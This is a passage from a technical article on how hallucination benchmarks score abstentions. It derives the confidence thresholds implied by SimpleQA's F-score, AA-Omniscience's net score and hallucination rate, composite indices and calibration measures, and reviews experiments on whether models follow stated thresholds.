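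The result depends on the size of the penalty. If the one penalised benchmark deducted 3 points per error, the method would gain 22 points there, enough to outweigh its losses on the other nine. On the credit scale, the same benchmark would add only 5.5 points, and the method would lose again. One extra test can therefore change the incentives, but only if it has a heavy penalty or a large weight in the average.

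Open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question, could remove the need to penalise errors on every benchmark. Suppose nine benchmarks score only accuracy and a tenth penalises wrong answers. If each stated its rule, a model could guess on the nine and abstain when unsure on the tenth. The developer would then have no reason to reject a method that makes the model abstain only when the rule favours it.

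For now this is an argument about incentives. The published experiment uses SimpleQA, which already labels abstentions separately. An open-rubric SWE-bench would also need to let models decline to submit a patch. It would test a different skill, because a model would have to judge whether its code will pass tests it may not be able to see.

### The SimpleQA case study

In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open or closed rubrics give developers more reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The method is the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice, then gives its first answer if it judges that the two agree and abstains if they don't.

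The closed rubric gave the models only the question, and the open rubric added the scoring rule for a threshold of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The researchers collected two answers per question for each version of the prompt, and GPT-4.1 graded them. The baseline score is the average score of the same two answers that the consistency check compares, so chance variation in the answers affects both the baseline and the consistency check's score, which makes the comparison between them more precise.

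The researchers ran the models in February 2026 with default settings, and they warn that the experiment is not a controlled comparison between models. There is also some doubt about which version of GPT-5 they used, because the article lists GPT-5 but a copy of the notes on the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists GPT-5.2. Both give the same total cost for the experiment, $2,778.56.

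The table shows the average score per question at penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Method | Rule hidden, no penalty | Rule hidden, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | baseline | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | with mitigation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | baseline | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | with mitigation | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
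| Grok 4 | baseline | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | with mitigation | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | baseline | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | with mitigation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The consistency check lowers every model's score under ordinary closed-rubric accuracy. GPT-5, for example, falls from 0.49 to 0.42. Under the open rubric, the check raises every score, and GPT-5 rises from 0.18 to 0.30 at a penalty of 1. The check also helps at penalties of 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check, while closed-rubric accuracy discourages them.

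Even though the prompt stated the rule, all four models had negative scores without the check at penalties of 3 and 9. They would have scored higher by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues describe this as strong overconfidence, though the models may also have applied the rule badly. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, so they didn't ignore the rule entirely.

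### What the penalty does and what stating it adds

The conclusion about open rubrics does not separate the effect of penalising errors from the effect of telling the model about the penalty. The published scores allow a rough separation at a penalty of 1. In the next table, the first two columns of figures show how much the consistency check adds to the score, first with the rule hidden and then with it stated. The last two show how much stating the rule adds, first without the check and then with it.

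| Model | Check added, rule hidden | Check added, rule stated | Rule stated, no check | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5 | +0.23 | +0.12 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Grok 4 | +0.19 | +0.04 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

When the penalty was hidden, the check improved the scores of all four models, and it helped three of them more than it did when the penalty was stated. This makes sense because a model told about the penalty already withholds some doubtful answers, which leaves fewer errors for the check to catch. For Grok 4, adding the rule to the prompt improved the score about as much as the check did, without requiring an extra answer and judgement.

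The check would also raise scores under a much smaller hidden penalty. With the rule hidden, it removes about 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers per 100 questions and about 19 of its wrong ones, so it raises the score once an error loses more than roughly half a point. The threshold is even lower for the other three models. The benefit grows with the penalty, and at 9 points per error, GPT-5's closed-rubric score would rise from about −3.5 to about −0.8. A developer judged only by a penalised score would therefore have good reason to adopt the check whether or not the prompt mentioned the penalty.

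The open rubric's advantage must come from the case with no penalty, where a closed rubric makes the check look harmful. But the model is instructed never to abstain at $t=0$, so the researchers replaced the consistency check there with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. Unsurprisingly, choosing between two answers raises accuracy by a point or two, while replacing some answers with "I don't know" lowers it by several. The original check would almost certainly have lowered accuracy at $t=0$ under the open rubric as well.

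This design is defensible because a system can switch from abstaining to choosing only if it knows which rule applies, and with a closed rubric it doesn't. The experiment shows that a system that adapts to a stated rule can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and errors, but not that stating the rule makes one unchanged method better at every penalty. It would be useful to apply the answer-picking step to the closed-rubric questions too, to measure how much of the gain at $t=0$ is due to the rubric.

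Wu and colleagues tested more directly the effect of stating the rule, using six models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each of the three developers. They scored each model's answers the same way whether or not the prompt stated the rule, and averaged the scores over three wordings of each prompt. The table gives the average across all six models on medical exam questions (MedQA), MMLU and GPQA. A score of 1 means every answer was correct.

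| Points for correct / wrong | Threshold | MedQA, hidden → stated | MMLU, hidden → stated | GPQA, hidden → stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −8 | 0.89 | −0.619 → −0.573 | −0.412 → −0.361 | −3.661 → −3.471 |
| 1 / −4 | 0.80 | 0.100 → 0.123 | 0.215 → 0.233 | −1.593 → −1.519 |
| 4 / −1 | 0.20 | 0.774 → 0.772 | 0.802 → 0.799 | 0.346 → 0.341 |
| 8 / −1 | 0.11 | 0.797 → 0.793 | 0.821 → 0.818 | 0.410 → 0.400 |

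Stating the rule helped a little when the penalty for errors was large and hurt very slightly when it was small. The questions had four options, so at the two lowest thresholds even a blind guess scored better on average than a refusal. With 8 points off per error, a model could achieve the largest improvement in this experiment, 0.19 on GPQA, by withholding only between two and three wrong answers per 100 questions. Grok 4's improvement of 0.20 on SimpleQA, where each error lost one point, would require withholding about 20. Newer models may respond to a stated rule more than the 2024 models did, although the two experiments used different kinds of question and different penalties.

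The older models could do better when the researchers split the task into separate steps, a method called prompt chaining. The model answers the question, estimates its confidence in a second prompt, and decides in a third whether answering is worthwhile. With a penalty of 8 points per error, this raised the average GPQA score from −3.47 to −1.31. On the same test, o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored −1.69 with the rule hidden, −1.74 with it stated and −0.52 with prompt chaining. So a model that scores poorly under an open rubric may still have usable information about its own reliability, some of which a different procedure might bring out. Prompt chaining lowered average scores at the two low thresholds, where the models kept refusing questions they should have answered.

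Neither experiment fully isolates the effect of the numbers in the rule. The closed-rubric prompts didn't mention abstaining, so the open-rubric prompts added permission to abstain as well as the points for doing so. A third prompt that allows "I don't know" but leaves out the points would separate the two effects.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini with no penalty

Kalai and colleagues also repeated the comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. They used only the rule for $t=0$, under which a model should always make its best guess. Neither model used the mitigation, so the two conditions differ only in their prompts.

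| Model | Rubric | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | closed | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | closed | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | open, no penalty | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | open, no penalty | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt stated the scoring rule, which favoured guessing, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and moved from 4.6 points behind o4-mini to 1.6 points ahead. Both differences are statistically significant. GPT-5-mini had been behind because it declined questions, so closed-rubric accuracy ranked the two models in the wrong order for accuracy when both guess. This result is better evidence for open rubrics than the four-model experiment.

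The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. Under the open rubric it answered about a further 62% of the test's questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its results on the other questions stayed about the same, roughly 9% of the extra answers were correct. At any threshold much above 0.1, it would have been better to abstain on most of those questions.

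Claude Opus 4.5 shows a milder version of the same effect. Its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 under the rule that instructed it to guess, and its gap to GPT-5 shrank from 12 points to 4. The other three large models barely changed. Under the closed rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 had declined about a third of the questions, far more than the other three, so caution explains much of what looked like a lack of knowledge.

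### What only a closed rubric can test

An open rubric can hide how a model behaves when the prompt gives no scoring rule, as the GPT-5-mini comparison also shows. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini gave almost the same share of wrong answers when told to guess, but without any instructions o4-mini gave nearly four times as many as GPT-5-mini. A model could follow every stated threshold and still invent facts whenever the prompt doesn't mention one. Most chatbot prompts are like this, since users rarely say how confident they want the model to be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics have the advantage of resembling real use more closely.

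Closed rubrics could also test whether a model can distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones. In another example from the *Nature* article, the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three made up answers, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A false expansion of an acronym usually does less harm than a false capacity limit for a lift. If an evaluator states a threshold for each question, the model doesn't have to make that distinction itself. It would have to in a closed-rubric test with a heavier hidden penalty for the lift question, but someone would first have to decide how much worse that error is, and open rubrics were meant to avoid that judgement.

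Wu and colleagues raise the same difficulty in medicine. A patient's notes may describe several other illnesses that would make a wrong treatment much more dangerous, but they won't state a penalty of 8 points. Either a person has to turn the description into numbers, or the model has to work out from the text how careful to be.

Both kinds of rubric, as Kalai and colleagues use them, also sort every reply into correct, incorrect or abstained. People express doubt in many other ways, such as saying "I would guess", leaving out a detail they aren't sure of, or asking what the question means. Kalai and colleagues think that evaluations should eventually take account of such replies. They don't expect exact probabilities to suit ordinary conversation, where "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th" would sound odd.

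## Benchmarks that score abstention, and the thresholds they imply

Any score that treats abstentions differently from wrong answers has a confidence threshold, even if its designers never mention one. The threshold is the probability of being correct above which answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining. For some scores now in use, it is a fixed number such as 0.5. For others, it depends on how the model does on the rest of the test, so the best decision can differ between two models with the same confidence in an answer.

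### SimpleQA's F-score

Wei and colleagues wanted a single number for SimpleQA that would reward both accuracy and caution. In 2024 they proposed an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on answered questions. If a model gets $c$ of $N$ questions right and $w$ wrong, this works out as

$$F = \frac{2}{\frac{N}{c} + \frac{c+w}{c}} = \frac{2c}{N + (c+w)},$$

or twice the number of correct answers, divided by the number of questions plus the number answered.

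Suppose the model now answers one more question, with a probability $p$ of being right. The denominator grows by 1 whatever happens, and the numerator grows by $2p$ on average. The expected score rises if

$$\frac{2c + 2p}{N + c + w + 1} > \frac{2c}{N + c + w}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{F}{2}.$$

The threshold is therefore half the model's current F-score, and since $F$ can't exceed 1, the threshold never exceeds 0.5. Wei and colleagues, who thank Adam Kalai for pointing out the problem, show in an appendix that an answer with a better than even chance of being correct always raises the F-score. The F-score encourages guessing more strongly than this result suggests, because the threshold is below 0.5 whenever $F$ is below 1. The table gives their 2024 results for six of the eight models they tested, with thresholds calculated from the F-scores.

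| Model | Correct | Wrong | F-score | Implied threshold | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 44.8 | 0.22 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 38.4 | 0.19 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0 | 0.18 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 29.3 | 0.15 | −13.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 8.6 | 0.04 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 8.2 | 0.04 | −14.5 |

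Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% of the questions. If it had answered those too and got one in five of them right, its F-score would have risen from 35.0 to 35.9. With a one-point penalty for each error, the same answers would have lowered its score from −7.2 to −28.2 per 100 questions.

The moving threshold also means that the F-score rewards weaker models more for guessing. In the ten-question example used for the threshold rules, the best F-score is about 0.66, from answering the seven questions the model is most likely to get right, which puts the threshold at 0.33. That model should decline a question it has a 30% chance of getting right, while GPT-4o, with its lower F-score, should answer a question on which it has the same chance. An evaluator also cannot state the threshold in the prompt, because it depends on a result that is unknown until the test is over.

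The F-score remained in use for a while despite these objections. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) reuses it, along with SimpleQA's three grades.

Wei and colleagues also described an alternative without this loophole, which subtracts a chosen penalty for each wrong answer and averages the points. They noted that the choice of penalty would be somewhat arbitrary. With a penalty of 9, a model would need to be right on more than 90% of the questions it answered to get a positive score. None of the eight models they tested would have had a positive score even with a penalty of 1.

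### AA-Omniscience and the net score

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of language models, built a benchmark around that one-point penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites the preprint by Kalai and colleagues as the reason for moving away from accuracy. The original version had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An agent based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. Models answer from memory, without web search.

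A grader model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted. With $c$ correct, $w$ incorrect, $h$ partially correct and $a$ unanswered, the score is

$$100 \cdot \frac{c - w}{c + h + w + a} .$$

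Artificial Analysis gives one point for a correct answer and minus one for a wrong one. It first called the result the Omniscience Index and now calls it the net score. Anthropic also uses "net score" for this scheme in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

Under the net score, partially correct answers earn nothing, so an answer is worth giving if it is more likely to be fully correct than wrong. The threshold is therefore 0.5 when an answer can only be right or wrong. CRAG, a 2024 benchmark from Meta for systems that answer questions using retrieved web pages, also deducts a point for an error but gives half a point for an answer with minor flaws. An answer with a 40% chance of being fully right, a 20% chance of being slightly flawed and a 40% chance of being wrong would earn an average of 0.1 points under CRAG and zero under the net score.

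The AA-Omniscience prompt gives models only part of the scoring rule. It asks them to make it clear if they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This implies that the confidence threshold for answering is above 0, but not whether it is 0.1 or 0.9. A model that declines only when it is less than 20% sure has arguably followed the instruction, yet it loses points on average on answers it gives with 20% to 50% confidence. A negative net score is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than it would be if the prompt stated the point values.

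Benchmarks also differ in what they count as an abstention. Under SimpleQA's grading instructions, a hedged guess counts as right or wrong like any other guess. In AA-Omniscience, a reply that admits ignorance and then suggests two candidates counts as not attempted, even if one of them is correct. Hedging can therefore turn a likely error into an abstention on AA-Omniscience, but not on SimpleQA.

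In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the score and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point instead, which would lower the threshold to 1/3 and lift many models above zero. That change may not be needed. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, most of these models would have been more useful saying nothing, at least on questions this hard. The penalty is supposed to represent how harmful a wrong answer is, and it would no longer do so if it were chosen to make the ranking look more sensible.

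No model led in every subject. Grok 4 scored highest on health questions and GPT-5.1 on business questions, and wrong answers lost one point in both subjects.

### The hallucination rate and its denominator

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which journalists quote often and readers can easily misunderstand. It is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct:

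$$H = \frac{w}{h + w + a} .$$

The denominator excludes correct answers, so a rate of 80% means that the model gave wrong answers to 80% of the questions it didn't get right, and declined or gave partial answers to the rest. It doesn't mean that 80% of all the model's answers are false.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more* reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis listed the same record accuracy. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43, or about 37, and abstained or gave partial answers on only about 6. Because it rarely abstained, its accuracy was also higher, since some of its guesses must have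 been right.

The next table breaks down the results of several models in the same way. The test versions are not directly comparable. Some figures are calculated from rounded results, so they could be off by about a point.

| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 5 |
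| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku beat GPT-5 on the net score with fewer than half as many correct answers, because it abstained far more often. GPT-5.5 has the worst hallucination rate in the table but the best net score of the models on version 1. A model that rarely abstains can still do well under a one-point penalty if it gets enough answers right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had earlier taken the lead with 13 points, mainly through its accuracy, which was 14 points above Grok 4's.

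The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose one model gets 40 questions right and 40 wrong and declines 20, while its successor gets 60 right and 30 wrong and declines 10. The successor makes fewer errors, but its hallucination rate is 75%, up from 67%.

Used alone, the rate has a threshold of 1, because answering instead of abstaining never lowers it. A wrong answer adds one to the numerator, and a correct answer takes one from the denominator, which also raises the rate if the model has made any errors. With 40 wrong answers among 60 replies that weren't correct, the rate is 66.7%. If the model replaces one abstention with a correct answer, the rate rises to 40 out of 59, or 67.8%.

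A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0%, the best possible. Artificial Analysis's leaderboard at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1%, with the next model at 12%. MiniCPM5-1B's name suggests that it has about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so it is unlikely to know many of the answers and presumably abstained on nearly all the questions. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

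### Version 1.1 and the leaders in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026, with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's account of its methods, it dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, corrected some others and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version as a result. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers, as Gemini models did at first. The scoring rule is still one point for a correct answer and minus one for a wrong one.

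Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon as the leader with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Less than a year earlier, a score of 4.8 was enough to lead on the easier version, so the best models have improved a great deal. An always-abstaining model would no longer come anywhere near the top. (Newer models may have changed the order. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, discusses as already released, are not among these leaders.)

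Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, about nine points more than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also makes roughly 17 more errors per 100 questions. It is the better choice until the penalty for an error reaches a little over half a point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.35. Above that threshold, Gemini 4 Carbon is better. If partial answers are ignored, Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 93% of the questions it answered and Claude Fable 5.1 on about 76%.

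Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but isn't in the top three on the net score. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it answered 4% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the rest. If it had got more than about 48% of the questions right, its net score would have been above 46, enough for the top three, so it must have declined or only partly answered at least about half the test. It is safer than Gemini 4 Carbon, but too cautious to get the highest net score when a wrong answer loses one point.

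### The threshold inside a composite index

Far more people see the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of nine evaluations, than see the net score. The index has included AA-Omniscience since January 2026, but it doesn't use the net score. In the current version, accuracy contributes 10% of the index and the "non-hallucination rate", $1 - H$, contributes 5%. Accuracy alone has a threshold of 0 and the hallucination rate alone has a threshold of 1, so the combination has a threshold in between, which can be calculated from the weights.

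Let $A$ be the model's accuracy, so this part of the index is worth $10A + 5(1-H)$ points. On a test of $N$ questions, a correct answer in place of an abstention raises $A$ by $1/N$ and, on a long test, raises $H$ by about $H/(N(1-A))$. A wrong answer leaves $A$ unchanged and raises $H$ by $1/(N(1-A))$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right therefore increases the total if

$$10p > \frac{5\,(pH + 1 - p)}{1 - A}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{1}{3 - 2A - H} .$$

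For a model that has declined every question so far, both $A$ and $H$ are 0 and the threshold is 1/3. The threshold is about 0.58 for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 1 for Claude Fable 5.1. At a threshold of about 1, even an extra answer that was certain to be right would leave the index almost unchanged, because it would shrink the denominator of the hallucination rate, and the resulting rise in that rate would offset the gain in accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 could still improve its index by replacing wrong answers with right ones or with abstentions.

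This was probably unintended. The formula sets the highest confidence threshold for models that know a lot and seldom decline, and a lower one for models that know little, for reasons unrelated to how harmful an error is. Declining all 3,000 questions scores 5 of the 15 available points, slightly more than the 4.9 or so that GPT-5's results on the original version would score under these weights. Using the net score instead would give every model the same threshold.

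### Scoring stated confidence

Humanity's Last Exam deals with uncertainty without rewarding abstention. Its prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence level between 0% and 100%. Accuracy counts only the answers, so the threshold is 0. The confidence levels go into a separate calibration error. Evaluators sort the answers into groups $b$ with similar stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

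$$\text{calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b)^2},$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in the group. If half of a model's answers have 90% confidence and are right 50% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are right 30% of the time, the gaps are 40 and 30 points and the error is about 35 points.

The loophole described earlier, being wrong every time with 0% confidence, has a less extreme version. A model that gets 30% of the questions right and states 30% confidence on every one also has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. Another model with the same accuracy might state 100% confidence on the questions it gets right and 0% on the rest. Its calibration error would also be zero, though its confidence would be much more useful.

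Under the exam's grading instructions, a plain abstention would also get the worst possible combination of correctness and confidence. The judge model has to record confidence as 100 if a reply doesn't state any, so it would mark a reply of only "I don't know" as wrong with 100% confidence.

Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from the exam, with the same request for a confidence level. It reports the share of correct answers, which makes up 10% of its Intelligence Index. The stated confidence does not affect the index.

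The company makes fuller use of confidence in its Decision Index, a separate ranking meant mainly for models that choose among fixed options and give a probability for each. If $q$ is the probability of the chosen answer and $y$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if not, Artificial Analysis gives each question a Decision Score of

$$50\,\bigl(1 + y - (q - y)^2\bigr) .$$

The Decision Score is the average credit-scale score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 (derived earlier), multiplied by 100. A model that always abstains scores 50, so a score of 55 is only slightly better than declining every question.

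The Decision Score distinguishes the two models with the same calibration error. The one that always states 30% averages 54.5, and the one whose stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones averages 65. Evaluators do not need to tell the model a threshold, because they apply every threshold to the probability it gives. This works best for models that output probabilities directly. For a chatbot that writes its confidence in its reply, the result depends on how well it can express its uncertainty as a number.

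One test in the Decision Index uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with an added option to decline. Any probability a model gives to "I don't know" reduces what it can give to its answer. Kalai and colleagues asked for established benchmarks to be changed to credit abstention, and this test comes close to that, although the main versions of the exam still don't credit it.

### Adoption by leaderboards since 2025

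Penalties for errors have become more visible since the preprint appeared. AA-Omniscience came out about two months later and was part of a widely used index by January 2026. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, includes it among its factuality benchmarks. Google's factual accuracy benchmark reports a "hedging rate" alongside accuracy, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* advises journalists to check that rate, since a model that hedges more may suit a newsroom better. A separate rate like this has no threshold until a reader decides how many correct answers to give up to avoid one error.

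These measures still carry little weight. The non-hallucination rate counts for 5% of the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis does not describe any credit for declining a task outright in the eight evaluations besides AA-Omniscience. According to Mowshowitz's list, OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra mostly covered coding, science and office work, and included the Intelligence Index as a whole. A developer who wants to do well on such charts has some reason to reduce confident errors, but much more reason to complete more tasks.

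Some newer tests for AI agents penalise mistakes in a way that can create a threshold without mentioning abstention. In AutomationBench-AA, where an agent carries out office tasks in simulated business software, the score for a task is the share of objectives the agent completes, or 0 if it breaks a rule along the way. Suppose an agent has completed four of five objectives and faces a risky last step. Stopping earns 0.8, success earns 1 and a broken rule earns 0, so by the general formula it should continue only if its chance of success exceeds 0.8. Before it has completed any objectives, stopping earns 0, so the threshold is 0. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives no credit to a document with a serious hallucination, but handing in nothing also earns no credit, so that rule gives no reason to abstain.

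Artificial Analysis has adopted penalties more than open rubrics. Its published prompts for AA-Omniscience, Humanity's Last Exam and its standard multiple-choice tests don't state the points for an error or an abstention, and the multiple-choice prompt requires a letter, with no option to decline. The AA-Omniscience prompt comes closest to an open rubric, since it ranks an abstention above a wrong answer. One sentence would be enough to add the points, because the net score has the same threshold for every question and every model. Such a sentence wouldn't help with the hallucination rate, which rewards a model for never answering, or with the composite index, whose threshold depends on the model's results. The SimpleQA study of four models in the *Nature* article did state the points, but it was a one-off experiment, not a standing leaderboard.

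The table lists each score with its threshold. In the formulas, $c$ and $w$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers out of $N$ questions.

| Score | Formula | Implied threshold | What the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, as on Humanity's Last Exam | $c/N$ | 0 | it must state a confidence level |
| SimpleQA's F-score | $2c/(N+c+w)$ | half the current score, at most 0.5 | only the question |
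| Wei and colleagues' alternative | $(c - Lw)/N$ | $L/(1+L)$; 0.9 for a penalty of 9 | only the question |
| AA-Omniscience net score | $100(c-w)/N$ | 0.5 | abstaining is better than an error |
| Net score with half the penalty, as Jackson and colleagues suggest | $100(c-0.5w)/N$ | 1/3 | not in use |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | $w/(N-c)$ | 1; answering never helps | abstaining is better than an error |
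| AA-Omniscience in the Intelligence Index | $10A + 5(1-H)$ | $1/(3-2A-H)$ | abstaining is better than an error |
| Decision Score | $50(1+y-(q-y)^2)$ per question | all from 0 to 1, equally weighted | needs no threshold; it gives probabilities |
| Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam | gap between confidence and accuracy | none | it must state a confidence level |

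## Whether models follow a stated threshold

The four large models in the SimpleQA study mostly abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but without the consistency check they scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. This could happen because a model poorly estimates how likely its answers are to be right, or because it estimates this well but fails to compare the estimate with the threshold. Several experiments from 2026 help distinguish these two faults.

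### What compliance requires

Moon calls a model threshold-compliant if it answers exactly when its own estimated probability of being correct exceeds $t$. That estimate may be wrong, so a badly overconfident model can comply perfectly and still lose points. To comply and score well, a model must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with $t$.

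Nobody can observe the estimate directly, but compliance has consequences that an evaluator can check. Let $q_i$ be the model's estimate for question $i$, and suppose that it doesn't depend on the threshold in the prompt. On a test of $N$ questions, a compliant model's coverage is

$$k(t) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : q_i > t\,\} .$$

If a model that follows the stated threshold $t$ declines a question at one threshold, it must also decline it at every higher one. Raising $t$ can therefore lower the model's coverage but can't increase it.

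Checking individual questions is stricter than checking coverage alone. Suppose a model takes a 100-question test twice, answering only the first fifty questions at a threshold of 0.5 and only the last fifty at 0.9. Its coverage is 50% both times, but at the higher threshold it answered fifty questions that it declined at the lower one.

A model can pass both checks without following the threshold, for example by declining every question or by answering only those with an even number of letters. An evaluator therefore also needs to know whether coverage falls as $t$ rises, and which questions the model stops answering. If the model's confidence estimates are accurate, the answers it gives at $t = 0.5$ but withholds at $t = 0.75$ should be right between 50% and 75% of the time.

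Even then, the cause of a bad score can remain unclear. In the ten-question example, a model with accurate confidence estimates that always used a cut-off of 50% scored −7.0 at a threshold of 0.9. So did a model that followed the threshold but assigned 95% confidence to answers that had a 60% chance of being correct. The two models answer the same seven questions at every threshold from 0.5 to just below 0.95, but better calibration would help only the second model. To distinguish them in this range, an experimenter has to measure the model's confidence separately or supply the probability that each answer is correct.

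### Twelve open checkpoints and one added line

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) from four fully open families: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The three from each family are one trained on example replies, one trained further on preferences between replies, and the released model. Some families share training data and methods, so the sample is narrower than 12 separate models would be.

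The test had 1,000 short factual questions, half from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers both well-known and obscure facts. The prompts used the credit wording from the *Nature* article. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored below the always-abstain baseline, at between −1.08 and −0.23 points per question on the penalty scale. The OLMo 3 checkpoints declined 48% to 70% of the questions, while the Tulu 3 checkpoints declined only 5% or 6%.

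Moon then added one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." For 500 of the questions, the table shows the percentage that each model declined to answer with and without this line. The last three models are from a smaller, exploratory part of the study.

| Model | No rule | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.75$ | $t=0.9$ | Line, no rule | Line, $t=0.5$ | Line, $t=0.75$ | Line, $t=0.9$ |
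|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, released | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, released | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B, released | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 81 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| SmolLM3 3B, released | 5 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 48 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
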